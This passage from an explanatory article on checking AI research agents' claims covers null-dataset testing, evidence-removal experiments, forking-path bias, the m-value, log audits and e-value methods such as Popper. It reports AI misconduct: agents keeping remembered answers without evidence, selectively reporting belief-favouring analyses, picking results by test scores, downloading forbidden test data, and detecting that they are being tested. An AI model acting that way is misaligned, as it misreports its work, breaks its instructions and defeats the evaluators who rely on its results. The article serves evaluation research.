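| 1,000 | 0.3% | 33% |
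| 3,000 | 0.1% | 14% |

Bounding the false-alarm rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 null datasets with no false alarms, or about 4,700 if one occurs. A Kosmos run can take up to 12 hours, so 3,000 runs could take 36,000 hours. Shuffling one dataset 3,000 times is easier than collecting 3,000 datasets, but it only measures the error rate on similar data.

Adding an evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. Putting an upper bound of 3% on the share of false reports the evaluator accepts requires 100 false reports, and the evaluator must reject all of them. A system with a 3% false positive rate would need more than 3,000 null datasets to produce that many.

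Measuring power takes far fewer datasets than measuring the false positive rate. If the system finds 60 of 100 planted effects, its power at that effect size is probably between 50% and 70%. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a base rate of 1%, going from 50% to 70% power only lowers the share of accepted claims that are false from about 17% to 12%. Most of the test datasets should therefore be null datasets.

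### Removing or reversing the evidence

A system can also give the right answer without using the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They made three edited versions of each question's data. One shuffled the order of cells and genes but left the evidence intact, another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third altered the data to support a different answer. For each question, they chose a statistic in advance and recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They dropped four other questions because the original data didn't support the official answer.

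Agents running three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was removed, they still earned 77% of the credit. Only 35% of those runs acknowledged that the question could not be answered from the data, and most of these gave the original answer anyway. In one run, Opus 5.5 noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

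When the data supported a different answer, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Zhang and Li call a correct answer evidence-grounded if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. Only 41% of runs met this standard. Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly, but only 31% of its runs were grounded, compared with 56% for the less accurate Haiku 4.5.

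An agent can have good reason to keep the original answer. In one altered dataset, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 decided that the gene was mislabelled and answered "rods". It was right about the biology and right to suspect the data. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it only slightly more often (67%).

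Hiding the gene names in ten of the tasks cut accuracy without data from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give, but barely changed accuracy with data. The agents also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. These results are probably the better guide to new discoveries, for which the system has no remembered answer. When the evidence for the original answer was removed, the agents still gave that answer about half the time, usually by ruling out the other options. This was partly due to the multiple-choice format. In the main set of tasks, when "the provided data are insufficient" was added as an option, the agents gave the original answer without its evidence 31% of the time, down from 77%, and were no less accurate on intact data.

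Zhang and Li tested the evaluators on the same runs. They paired runs on reversed data, one that followed the data and one that didn't, and measured how often an evaluator gave the first a higher score. A good evaluator would score near 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5. The benchmark's own scoring got 0.11 because it compares every answer with the original key. An AI judge that could read the analysis did little better, at 0.12. Telling the judge that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, and that matching the key was not enough, raised its score to 0.83.

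A judge of a real discovery has no answer key to copy, but it may have a strong opinion about the answer. A tester can use reversed data to check whether that opinion influences its verdict more than the analysis does.

### Rejecting sound data

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) built 203 tasks from public life-science datasets. They introduced a fault, such as contamination or mismatched labels, into the data for some tasks and left the rest clean. The instructions were the same either way, so an agent could not tell from them whether to expect a problem.

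Eight models each checked eight clean datasets and accepted them in only 19 of 64 checks. GPT-6 Astra handled the faulty datasets best, scoring 91 out of 100, but it accepted only one clean dataset. Claude Opus 5 scored 84 and accepted five clean ones. A test with only faulty data would have ranked Astra first without showing how often it rejects good data. An evaluator like that would let few false discoveries through but would also reject many real ones.

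Eight clean datasets are too few to compare the models reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is under 1% to 53% for Astra and 24% to 91% for Opus. The low overall rate is better supported, though all eight models saw the same eight datasets, so their results are not independent.

In other tasks, the data were fine but the obvious analysis was flawed. One task asked agents to find the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software looks for narrow regions by default, but this mark covers broad ones, so the program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but underestimates the marked area. Agents often noticed such problems without fully accounting for them. In 126 of the 425 evaluations where an agent fully recognised the problem, it got only half credit for reflecting the problem in its conclusions.

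### Effects nobody imagined, and tests the system recognises

Testers can only plant effects they have thought of. One of the fake signals in LIGO's earlier exercise was a short burst, and the search for merging stars didn't flag it, because it wasn't designed to find bursts. The measured power therefore applies to the kinds of effect the tester planted, and a novel discovery may not resemble any of them.

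Testers can reduce this problem by having outsiders design the effects and by using real surprises. In some tasks, Huang and colleagues asked the model what it expected, then showed it a genuine result that contradicted its expectation. Null datasets are less affected because nobody has to imagine the discovery, but testers still have to think of the traps, such as the effect of age on SOD2. It is safest to treat a false positive rate from shuffled data as a minimum.

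The system may also recognise that it is being tested. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, an agent read an old file name stored inside a compressed file and discovered that they had swapped data. They then passed every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program to remove such traces. They also checked all 2,944 runs and found no attempt to reach the answers or other files outside the test. But the content of the data can still reveal a test, as the misplaced eye gene did.

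A system that recognizes a test tends to look better than it is. If it spots a null dataset and reports nothing, the measured false positive rate will be too low, and an untrustworthy system may pass. Secrecy also has to be enforced. According to an internal LIGO document, the project's injections were "only blind by convention", since any member willing to break the rules could find the evidence. Testers of AI agents should keep records of injections where the agents can't reach them.

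The system can be told that some of its datasets are tests, as LIGO's analysts were, as long as it can't identify which ones. A tester can check this by mixing test and real datasets in equal numbers and asking the system to guess which are tests. If it is right much more than half the time, its measured error rates may apply only to tests. Because the system could hide its ability to distinguish the datasets, the tester should also train a separate program to do so. If that program succeeds, the files contain a clue that the system could be using.

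## Finding the analyses that were run but not reported

An agent can get a false result from real data without making a mistake a reviewer could point to. Suppose it looks for a link between SOD2 and heart scarring. It has to decide which patients to include, how to measure scarring, what else to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Each choice has several reasonable options, and different combinations give different results. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

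If there is no link, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests on the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. If the agent reports only its best test, a reader sees one sound analysis and can't tell that the agent ran 19 others. Corrections for testing many hypotheses, covered in the next section, only work if someone knows how many tests the agent ran.

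### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much this flexibility can change AI agents' conclusions. They chose four questions that human researchers have disagreed on: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs to use in the prompts, such as strong support for tougher or for looser immigration laws. Every prompt also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

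Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked under each belief. An agent tried ten specifications (complete sets of analytical choices) in each of ten rounds. It could see its earlier results throughout, and at the end it picked one of its 100 specifications to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Dozens of human research teams had already analysed the survey data used for the immigration question, which allows a comparison with the agents. Among the 42 teams with a recorded stance, those in favour of immigration tended to find that it raises support for welfare, and those against it tended to find the opposite. The two groups' average estimates were 0.028 apart, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents' estimates were 0.020 apart, which is 72% of the human gap. On the other three questions,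 the agents' results also leaned towards the beliefs in their prompts.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to produce a null dataset, with no real effect to find. Agents with opposed beliefs still reached opposed conclusions, on average 0.008 apart.

However, the prompts were blunt. They stated a political view and told the agent what the existing evidence generally shows, and every round began with a reminder of its perspective. The experiment shows the effect a user's opinion can have when the prompt keeps repeating it. An agent without such a prompt may be much less biased.

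Most of the reports looked sound. An AI reviewer built on GPT-5.4, a different company's model, checked each of the 160 reports for an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and the agents' results above come only from those. People with PhD-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These rates are rough, since the human reviewers often disagreed with each other and the AI reviewer matched their majority on only 28 of the 40.

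The reviewers saw a summary of the one reported specification, about as detailed as a published paper would give, and judged whether a competent researcher could defend it. Usually one could. The summary didn't show that the agent had set aside 99 other specifications, so even careful reviewers could have missed this.

### Exploration and selection

The logs of all 100 specifications showed where the beliefs had taken effect. In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical average results. Over the next nine rounds, the gap widened as they tried different kinds of analysis, which is bias in exploration. Agents then reported specifications whose results favoured their beliefs more than their last-round averages did, which is bias in selection. Both biases contributed substantially on all four questions.

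In one example, two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and set out to adjust for them. Each response is defensible, but an agent that looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will tend to end up with the answer it favors.

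The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most. Specifications based on the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while those based on net migration were more likely to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using net migration as anti-immigration agents.

A complete log exposes biased selection of results because it includes the unreported ones. But it can't include analyses that a biased agent never tried, so somebody has to run those, preferably with agents that start from other beliefs.

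### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is the probability that a sound analysis, drawn at random from those an analyst might have chosen, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model receives the dataset and the question and writes descriptions of researchers with opposed beliefs, plus a neutral one.
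2. Several agents take on each description and analyse the data independently, while software logs every specification they try.
3. One AI agent repairs errors in the specifications, and another rejects any that still have a major error.
4. The results that remain form a reference distribution.
5. The evaluator finds the share of these results that are at or below the reported one and the share that are at or above it, then doubles the smaller share.

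With t for the reported result, the formula is:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results ≤ t) and (share of results ≥ t)

Suppose ten agents produce 1,000 sound specifications for the SOD2 question, each with a Z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A score beyond about ±2 counts as statistically significant. The Z-score in the report under review is −2.9. If 20 specifications score −2.9 or lower, m is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, and if 300 do, m is 0.6.

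The p-value is about 0.004 in both cases because it depends only on the reported analysis. It is the probability that the same analysis would give a result at least this extreme in new data if there were no effect. The m-value is calculated by varying the analysis while keeping the data fixed. Neither value is the probability that the claim is true. They are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1, but a small p-value counts in favour of a claim, while a small m-value is a reason for caution about it.

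For the immigration question, the agents produced about 6,000 specifications at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 of them passed review. The middle 95% of their Z-scores ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so sound analyses of the same data could give either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these analyses had been typical of the distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

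They see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, which is probably part of the explanation. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents' specifications had gone through repair and review and the human ones had not. An analysis that underestimates its standard error will get an extreme Z-score even if nobody selected it. About a fifth of the human analyses also used types of model that the agents never tried.

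An m-value is only as reliable as the sample of analyses behind it, and that sample depends on the prompts, the AI model, the mix of beliefs and the reviewer. When GPT-5.4 agents produced the reference distribution instead, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is reassuring, though models from different companies can have similar tendencies. Specifications from one agent also resemble each other, so 1,000 specifications from ten agents contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The uncertainty should therefore be calculated by resampling whole runs.

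An unusual analysis can be the right one. If age affects both SOD2 and scarring, and only 20 of the 1,000 specifications adjust for age, the best analysis may have an m-value of 0.04. A low m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst made those choices, which are sometimes justified.

A high m-value doesn't rule out selective reporting. In the immigration data, a Z-score of 2.5 is a significant positive result, yet it lies within the range from −5.3 to 2.9 and so has an m-value above 0.05. An agent that searched for a positive result could report this one without being flagged. The evaluator should also look at the whole distribution. When sound analyses give significant results in both directions, the data don't settle the question, even if the reported result is typical.

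### Same estimates, different verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) studied the same immigration question by running two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, and another stated the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Stating this belief had almost no effect on either agent's average estimate, and the small changes in their verdicts could have been due to chance.

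This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but the two studies used different methods. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt instead of comparing two opposed beliefs. They also averaged all the estimates from each run, which hides any bias in which estimate the agent would have picked. The AI models were different too. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

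The third, blunter prompt instructed the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. The estimates again moved little. For Claude Code, the share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 with the neutral prompt. For Codex, the number of such runs rose only from 3 to 5.

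Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six survey questions. Claude Code wrote such a rule in 11 of 20 plans when the prompt was neutral and in 8 of 20 when it asked for confirmation.

Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With the neutral prompt, 11 runs had a rule and none of them declared support. With the confirmatory prompt, 8 runs had a rule and at least 6 of them declared support. One confirmatory run set aside the non-significant test that its main specification called for and used a looser count of results. A rule is weak protection when the prompt indicates which answer the user wants and the same agent writes and applies the rule. It is safer for the evaluator to write the rule and apply it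 directly to the estimates.

### What logs and code add

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four kinds of failure in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that do machine-learning research. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen, in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two classes.

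| Possible failure | What the systems did |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets) | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see earlier scores, and 18% when it couldn't. |
| Letting test data leak into training | Neither did this, but both sometimes used a subset of the data or made up a new dataset, and some of the papers did not disclose it. |
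| Reporting only the flattering metric | There was no sign of this, but the order in which the prompt listed the metrics affected the choice. |
| Selecting results after seeing the test scores | Both systems did this. |

The last failure is the machine-learning version of reporting the best of many analyses. Researchers keep a test set aside so they can measure a finished method once, on data not used to develop it. If a system tries many methods and reports the one with the highest test score, that score will be partly luck.

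To detect whether systems choose experiments by their test scores, Luo and colleagues gave each system five completed experiments to choose from. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that experiment before the reversal, but afterward it did so 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

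They also tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four failures. Half of the projects had the failure being tested for. Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, which is little better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones. Overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

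That is a real improvement, but a flag from the better-informed auditor is still weak evidence about any one paper. Its likelihood ratio is about 2.6, so if one paper in ten had the flaw, a flag would raise the probability from 10% to 22%. That is enough to justify opening the log but not rejecting the paper. Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

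Newer auditors do better when the records are well organised. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step of a project as a checkpoint. The system's "audit agents" can search these records, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis.

In the developers' comparison, eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the developers had inserted into a paper. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny and the developers were testing their own system. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of the agent.

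An automated test suggests that false claims are much easier to catch with the records than with the report alone. An auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol checked 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's research, half of which the team had falsified. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.97 out of 1 with the records and 0.27 with only the report.

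The same model scored lower on records from Kosmos. In one case, the team had raised a figure in the report from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true number instead of stating it. Evidence can be hard to find even when a developer releases every log.

An audit agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data against its instructions, a fault that nobody had planted. Queen and colleagues identified the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and continued. Without checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

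Code without logs reveals only some of what a report leaves out. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) used language models to extract the decisions from the scripts of 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, all about whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Around 7% to 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the written report. A reader can recover these from the final script, but needs a log to find analyses that the agent tried and deleted.

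### Checking a report, step by step

Before the agent sees the data, the evaluator writes down the outcome, the sample, the variables to adjust for, the main analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict. The agent can still go beyond this plan if its report labels those results as exploratory. If there is enough data, the evaluator should also withhold some until the agent has committed to a final analysis, and then use it once.

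While the agent works, software outside its control should record every command, result and version of the data. The record must cover every run, because even a perfect log of one run doesn't show whether a user ran the agent fifty times and kept the best result. Fifty runs would have cost about $84 in the immigration experiment. The provider's usage records could help establish how many runs there were.

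When the report arrives, the evaluator traces each number in it to a logged result and counts the specifications the agent tried. For the SOD2 claim, the log might contain 60 specifications, four with significant results, and the report might include only one of those four. If there were no link, chance would produce about three significant results on average. The claim would then be little more than a suggestion to test in other patients.

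The evaluator then reruns the analysis with other reasonable choices, changing one at a time to see which of them the result depends on. The evaluator can start with how the analysts measured the main variable and calculated the standard errors. In the immigration data, the sign of the effect depended most on the measure of immigration, and in the red-card analyses, Balaji and colleagues found that the standard errors best explained the verdicts. If the report has no logs, an evaluator who has the data can still use Agentic Bootstrap to see how unusual the result is.

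### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers often preregister a study by filing their plan with a public registry before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to suit the results. This protection is much weaker when a language model produces the data, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*.

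Suppose a researcher asks a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after some treatment. The model is available at any time, so the researcher can privately try different prompts until one gives the desired answer, preregister that prompt, and then run the study as if for the first time. Anyone who repeats the study with the same model and prompt may get the same answer, which would make the result look reproducible.

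Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering studies on a model that nobody can query yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a precise rule for which future models qualify. The study then uses the first qualifying model released after registration. For the models they considered, the median wait would have been about ten days.

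They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when essentially none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day had fewer calories about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, they counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The false effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test they preregistered, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

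The diary figures are less impressive than they look. In 31% of attempts, someone guessing at random on 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times. An effect produced by luck would therefore vanish on a fresh attempt about 69% of the time, close to the 73% observed. Only two combinations reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance, so the experiment provides little evidence about effects that a researcher has worked hard to produce.

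The reasoning behind the protocol is stronger than this evidence for it. Committing in advance removes the benefit of searching for a prompt that works, although a false effect can still appear by chance. Waiting for a better model would not be enough, since four of the six models released after the preregistration still showed a false effect under at least one combination. A researcher could also register many plans and mention only the one that succeeds. Registries try to prevent this by flagging near-duplicates and eventually making plans public.

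The protocol is for studies that use a model to label data. It offers less protection when an agent analyses an existing dataset, because the next model would receive the same data, and the researcher may already know which analysis gives the desired result. The plan then needs to be tested on data that neither the researcher nor the agent has seen.

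## Limiting false discoveries across many claims

An evaluator with a complete log can count the hypotheses an agent tested. The evidence required for each claim should depend on that count, because a test that works well for one hypothesis can still produce many false discoveries across a long list.

An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false positive for one hypothesis at a time. If an agent tests 2,000 hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold and all of them are false, about 100 will still pass. Every accepted claim will be wrong even though each test worked as designed.

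One remedy is to limit the chance of accepting any false claim. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses tested, so each of the 2,000 hypotheses would need a p-value below 0.000025. Many real effects would fail that test. If a false claim would lead only to a wasted follow-up experiment, it is usually better to limit the false discovery rate, for example by allowing an average of 10% of accepted claims to be false.

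### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to limit false discoveries in 1995. The evaluator ranks the p-values of all N hypotheses from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at each rank r with a limit of α × r ÷ N, where α is the target false discovery rate. The evaluator then finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that claim and every claim ranked before it.

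Suppose an agent has tested ten hypotheses, the target is 10%, and the five largest p-values are all above 0.2:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | No |

The evaluator accepts four claims, including the third, which missed its own limit. The Bonferroni correction would accept only two. The limits are set this way because a cut-off of 0.04 lets through about 4% of false claims, which is at most 0.4 claims out of ten, or 10% of the four accepted.

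### Why agents strain it

The procedure needs every p-value before it can accept anything, and its guarantee doesn't cover every way tests can depend on each other. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) explain in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* why this is a poor fit for agents. An agent chooses each step in response to earlier results, so its tests can depend on each other in almost any way. Someone may also stop the run based on the data, and nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses it will include.

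An ordinary p-value becomes unreliable when an agent can stop collecting data whenever it likes. If there is no real effect, an agent that collects data in up to ten equal batches, recalculates the p-value after each one and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will still report an effect about 19% of the time.

Choosing an analysis after seeing results also produces more false positives. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), researchers gave eleven language models 240 experiments each, after removing the treatment effect from the data. Each model tried different statistical adjustments over ten rounds and saw the resulting p-values. The models reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, about twice the expected 5%.

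The researchers then made the models fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, and the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. When they reran the same analyses on the complete data and kept the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The lower rate therefore came from fixing each analysis before seeing the data rather than from better analyses.

Statisticians have developed online procedures for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) presents research software built around one of these, LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget and each accepted claim earns some back, so the thresholds become very strict after a long run of failures. In one illustration with a 5% target, the second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048 but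 isn't accepted, because its threshold is about 0.0025. An agent using the software can't run a test without updating the budget.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true. With a fixed 5% threshold, 41% of the accepted claims were false. LORD reduced that to 1.1%, but the share of true hypotheses detected fell from 64% to 29%. That is about 58 true discoveries instead of 128, and on average less than one false discovery instead of 90. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much harm a false discovery would do.

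LORD's guarantee assumes that the p-value of a false claim is independent of the other p-values. Sargsyan's design meets this condition by giving each hypothesis its own share of the validation data, but this leaves little data for each test. Split equally among 50 hypotheses, each share would be only 2% of the data.

### E-values

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis. It is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence for the claim, as a small p-value is.

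Some likelihood ratios are e-values. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the alternative is that it lands heads 60% of the time. A head is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and a tail is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. If the coin is fair, heads and tails are equally likely, so the ratio averages 1.

An e-value can be thought of as the money a gambler ends up with after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a gambler who turns $1 into $50 was either very lucky or betting against a false null hypothesis.

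An agent's statistical tests usually produce p-values. This formula converts a p-value into an e-value, using a constant k between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses beforehand:

e = k × pᵏ⁻¹

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of e over that range is 1. With k = 0.5, the formula becomes e = 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 gives 50. A p-value of 0.25 gives 1, which leaves the evidence unchanged, and the largest possible p-value, 1, gives 0.5.

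To combine tests of the same claim, the evaluator multiplies their e-values into a running product, E. The claim is accepted once E reaches 1/α, where α is now the permitted false positive rate for that one claim. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the null hypothesis is true, each new e-value multiplies E by at most 1 on average, whatever the earlier results were, so E averages at most 1 whenever the agent stops.
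2. If E had more than an α chance of reaching 1/α, its average would be more than α × 1/α = 1, which contradicts the first line.

The agent can therefore look at every result, use it to choose the next test, and stop at any time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that combining p-values from sequential or dependent tests typically requires special corrections.

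This freedom requires stronger evidence. A single planned test at α = 0.1 needs a p-value of at most 0.1, but reaching an e-value of 10 with k = 0.5 requires a p-value of at most 0.0025.

The first line of the proof also requires each e-value to average at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen. If an agent ran a test with a p-value of 0.0088, which gives an e-value of 5.33, and then repeated it on the same data under another name, it would multiply 5.33 by 5.33 and get 28. The claim would pass even though the second test added no evidence.

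### Popper and the ZAP70 gene

Popper, the hypothesis-testing system mentioned earlier, is built on this rule. Huang, Jin and colleagues named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it (*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, 2025). The system tries to refute the null hypothesis that there is no effect, and it accepts a claim when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

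One agent designs the tests. It receives the claim, the earlier tests with their p-values, and a description of the available data, including the column names. It can't see the data values, so it can't choose a test based on which numbers look promising. The agent criticises and revises its proposal. A language model then scores the test's relevance to the claim and discards the test if the score is too low. Another agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.

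In one example, the claim was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 10, the run went like this:

| Round | What Popper tested | p | e | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does ZAP70's protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
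| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's activity? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Popper accepted the claim after the fourth round. Huang and colleagues say the system simply records a failed test and moves on, but their printed total of 30.78 is right only if the failed test counts as p = 1. Skipping the test would give a total of about 61.

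Counting a crashed test is safer than skipping it. An agent's code might crash more often when the data are unfavourable, and skipping crashed tests would then leave out bad results without anyone noticing. A crashed test that counts as an e-value of 0.5 can never help a claim, because 0.5 is the lowest e-value the formula can give when k = 0.5.

### How well Popper controlled its errors

The developers tested Popper on hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection drawn from published research in six fields, and on two sets of biological claims, about which genes regulate interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They shuffled the data to produce null datasets and set the permitted false positive rate to 0.1. They also tried versions of the system with one part changed:

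| Measured false positive rate | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| No relevance check | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 |

Popper's false positive rate stayed close to its target. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, produced roughly two to three times as many false positives. It assumes that the tests are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early. Both results come from fairly easy null data, because shuffling also removes misleading links such as those caused by age. Popper's power was 0.64 on DiscoveryBench and 0.58 and 0.59 on the biological claims.

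The developers also recruited nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians to test 18 of the interleukin-2 claims, half of them null. Popper's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it worked 9.7 times faster. But nine null claims are far too few to show that the error rates are equal. Two participants also described themselves as beginners in analysing genetic data, so the group was less expert than the comparison suggests.

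### A guarantee that depends on a model's judgment

Removing the relevance check roughly tripled or quadrupled Popper's error rate on the biological claims. The proof bounds the error only if the effect in every test must be absent when the main claim is false. Otherwise, a test can find a real effect that has no bearing on the claim. For example, many genes are more active in immune cells than elsewhere, and a test for that difference would give each of them a tiny p-value, whether or not it regulates interleukin-2.

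The ZAP70 tests don't clearly satisfy the condition. Two genes that are active in the same kinds of immune cell tend to be active in the same tissues, even if neither regulates the other. Rare variants in ZAP70 could also affect immune traits without involving interleukin-2. These two tests raised the product above 10. Biologists have other evidence that ZAP70 helps to trigger interleukin-2 production, so the conclusion is right, but a total of 30.8 overstates how much these tests support it.

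The design agent's instructions state the condition and require the agent to check it rigorously. The relevance checker's instructions are looser. It judges whether a test gives direct evidence or insight into a mechanism, and a test can do that without meeting the condition. Three of the developers rated 90 proposed tests by the same rubric and found 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% by the checker's ratings. An evaluator who uses such a system should ask whether each test result that raised the product could have occurred if the claim were false.

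The false positive rate also depends heavily on the model. The main results came from Claude Sonnet 3.5. On the interleukin-2 claims, with the same formula and threshold, the rate was 78% for the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 and 3% for OpenAI's o1.

The developers had o1 classify 128 failed runs by cause and checked a sample of its labels by hand. The most common problem was a misinterpreted p-value (36%), followed by tests too weak to settle the question (28%), tests that broke the logical condition (17%) and faulty code (9%). Only one run involved an invented result.

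In one failure, the design agent proposed a sensible test of whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. But the other agent looked up variants that affect RAB39A's activity in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not produce interleukin-2. It reported a very small p-value, and Popper accepted a false claim. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) uses this case to argue that, as well as reanalysing existing databases, agents should design new experiments whose results would differ depending on whether the claim is true.

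### From one claim to many: e-BH

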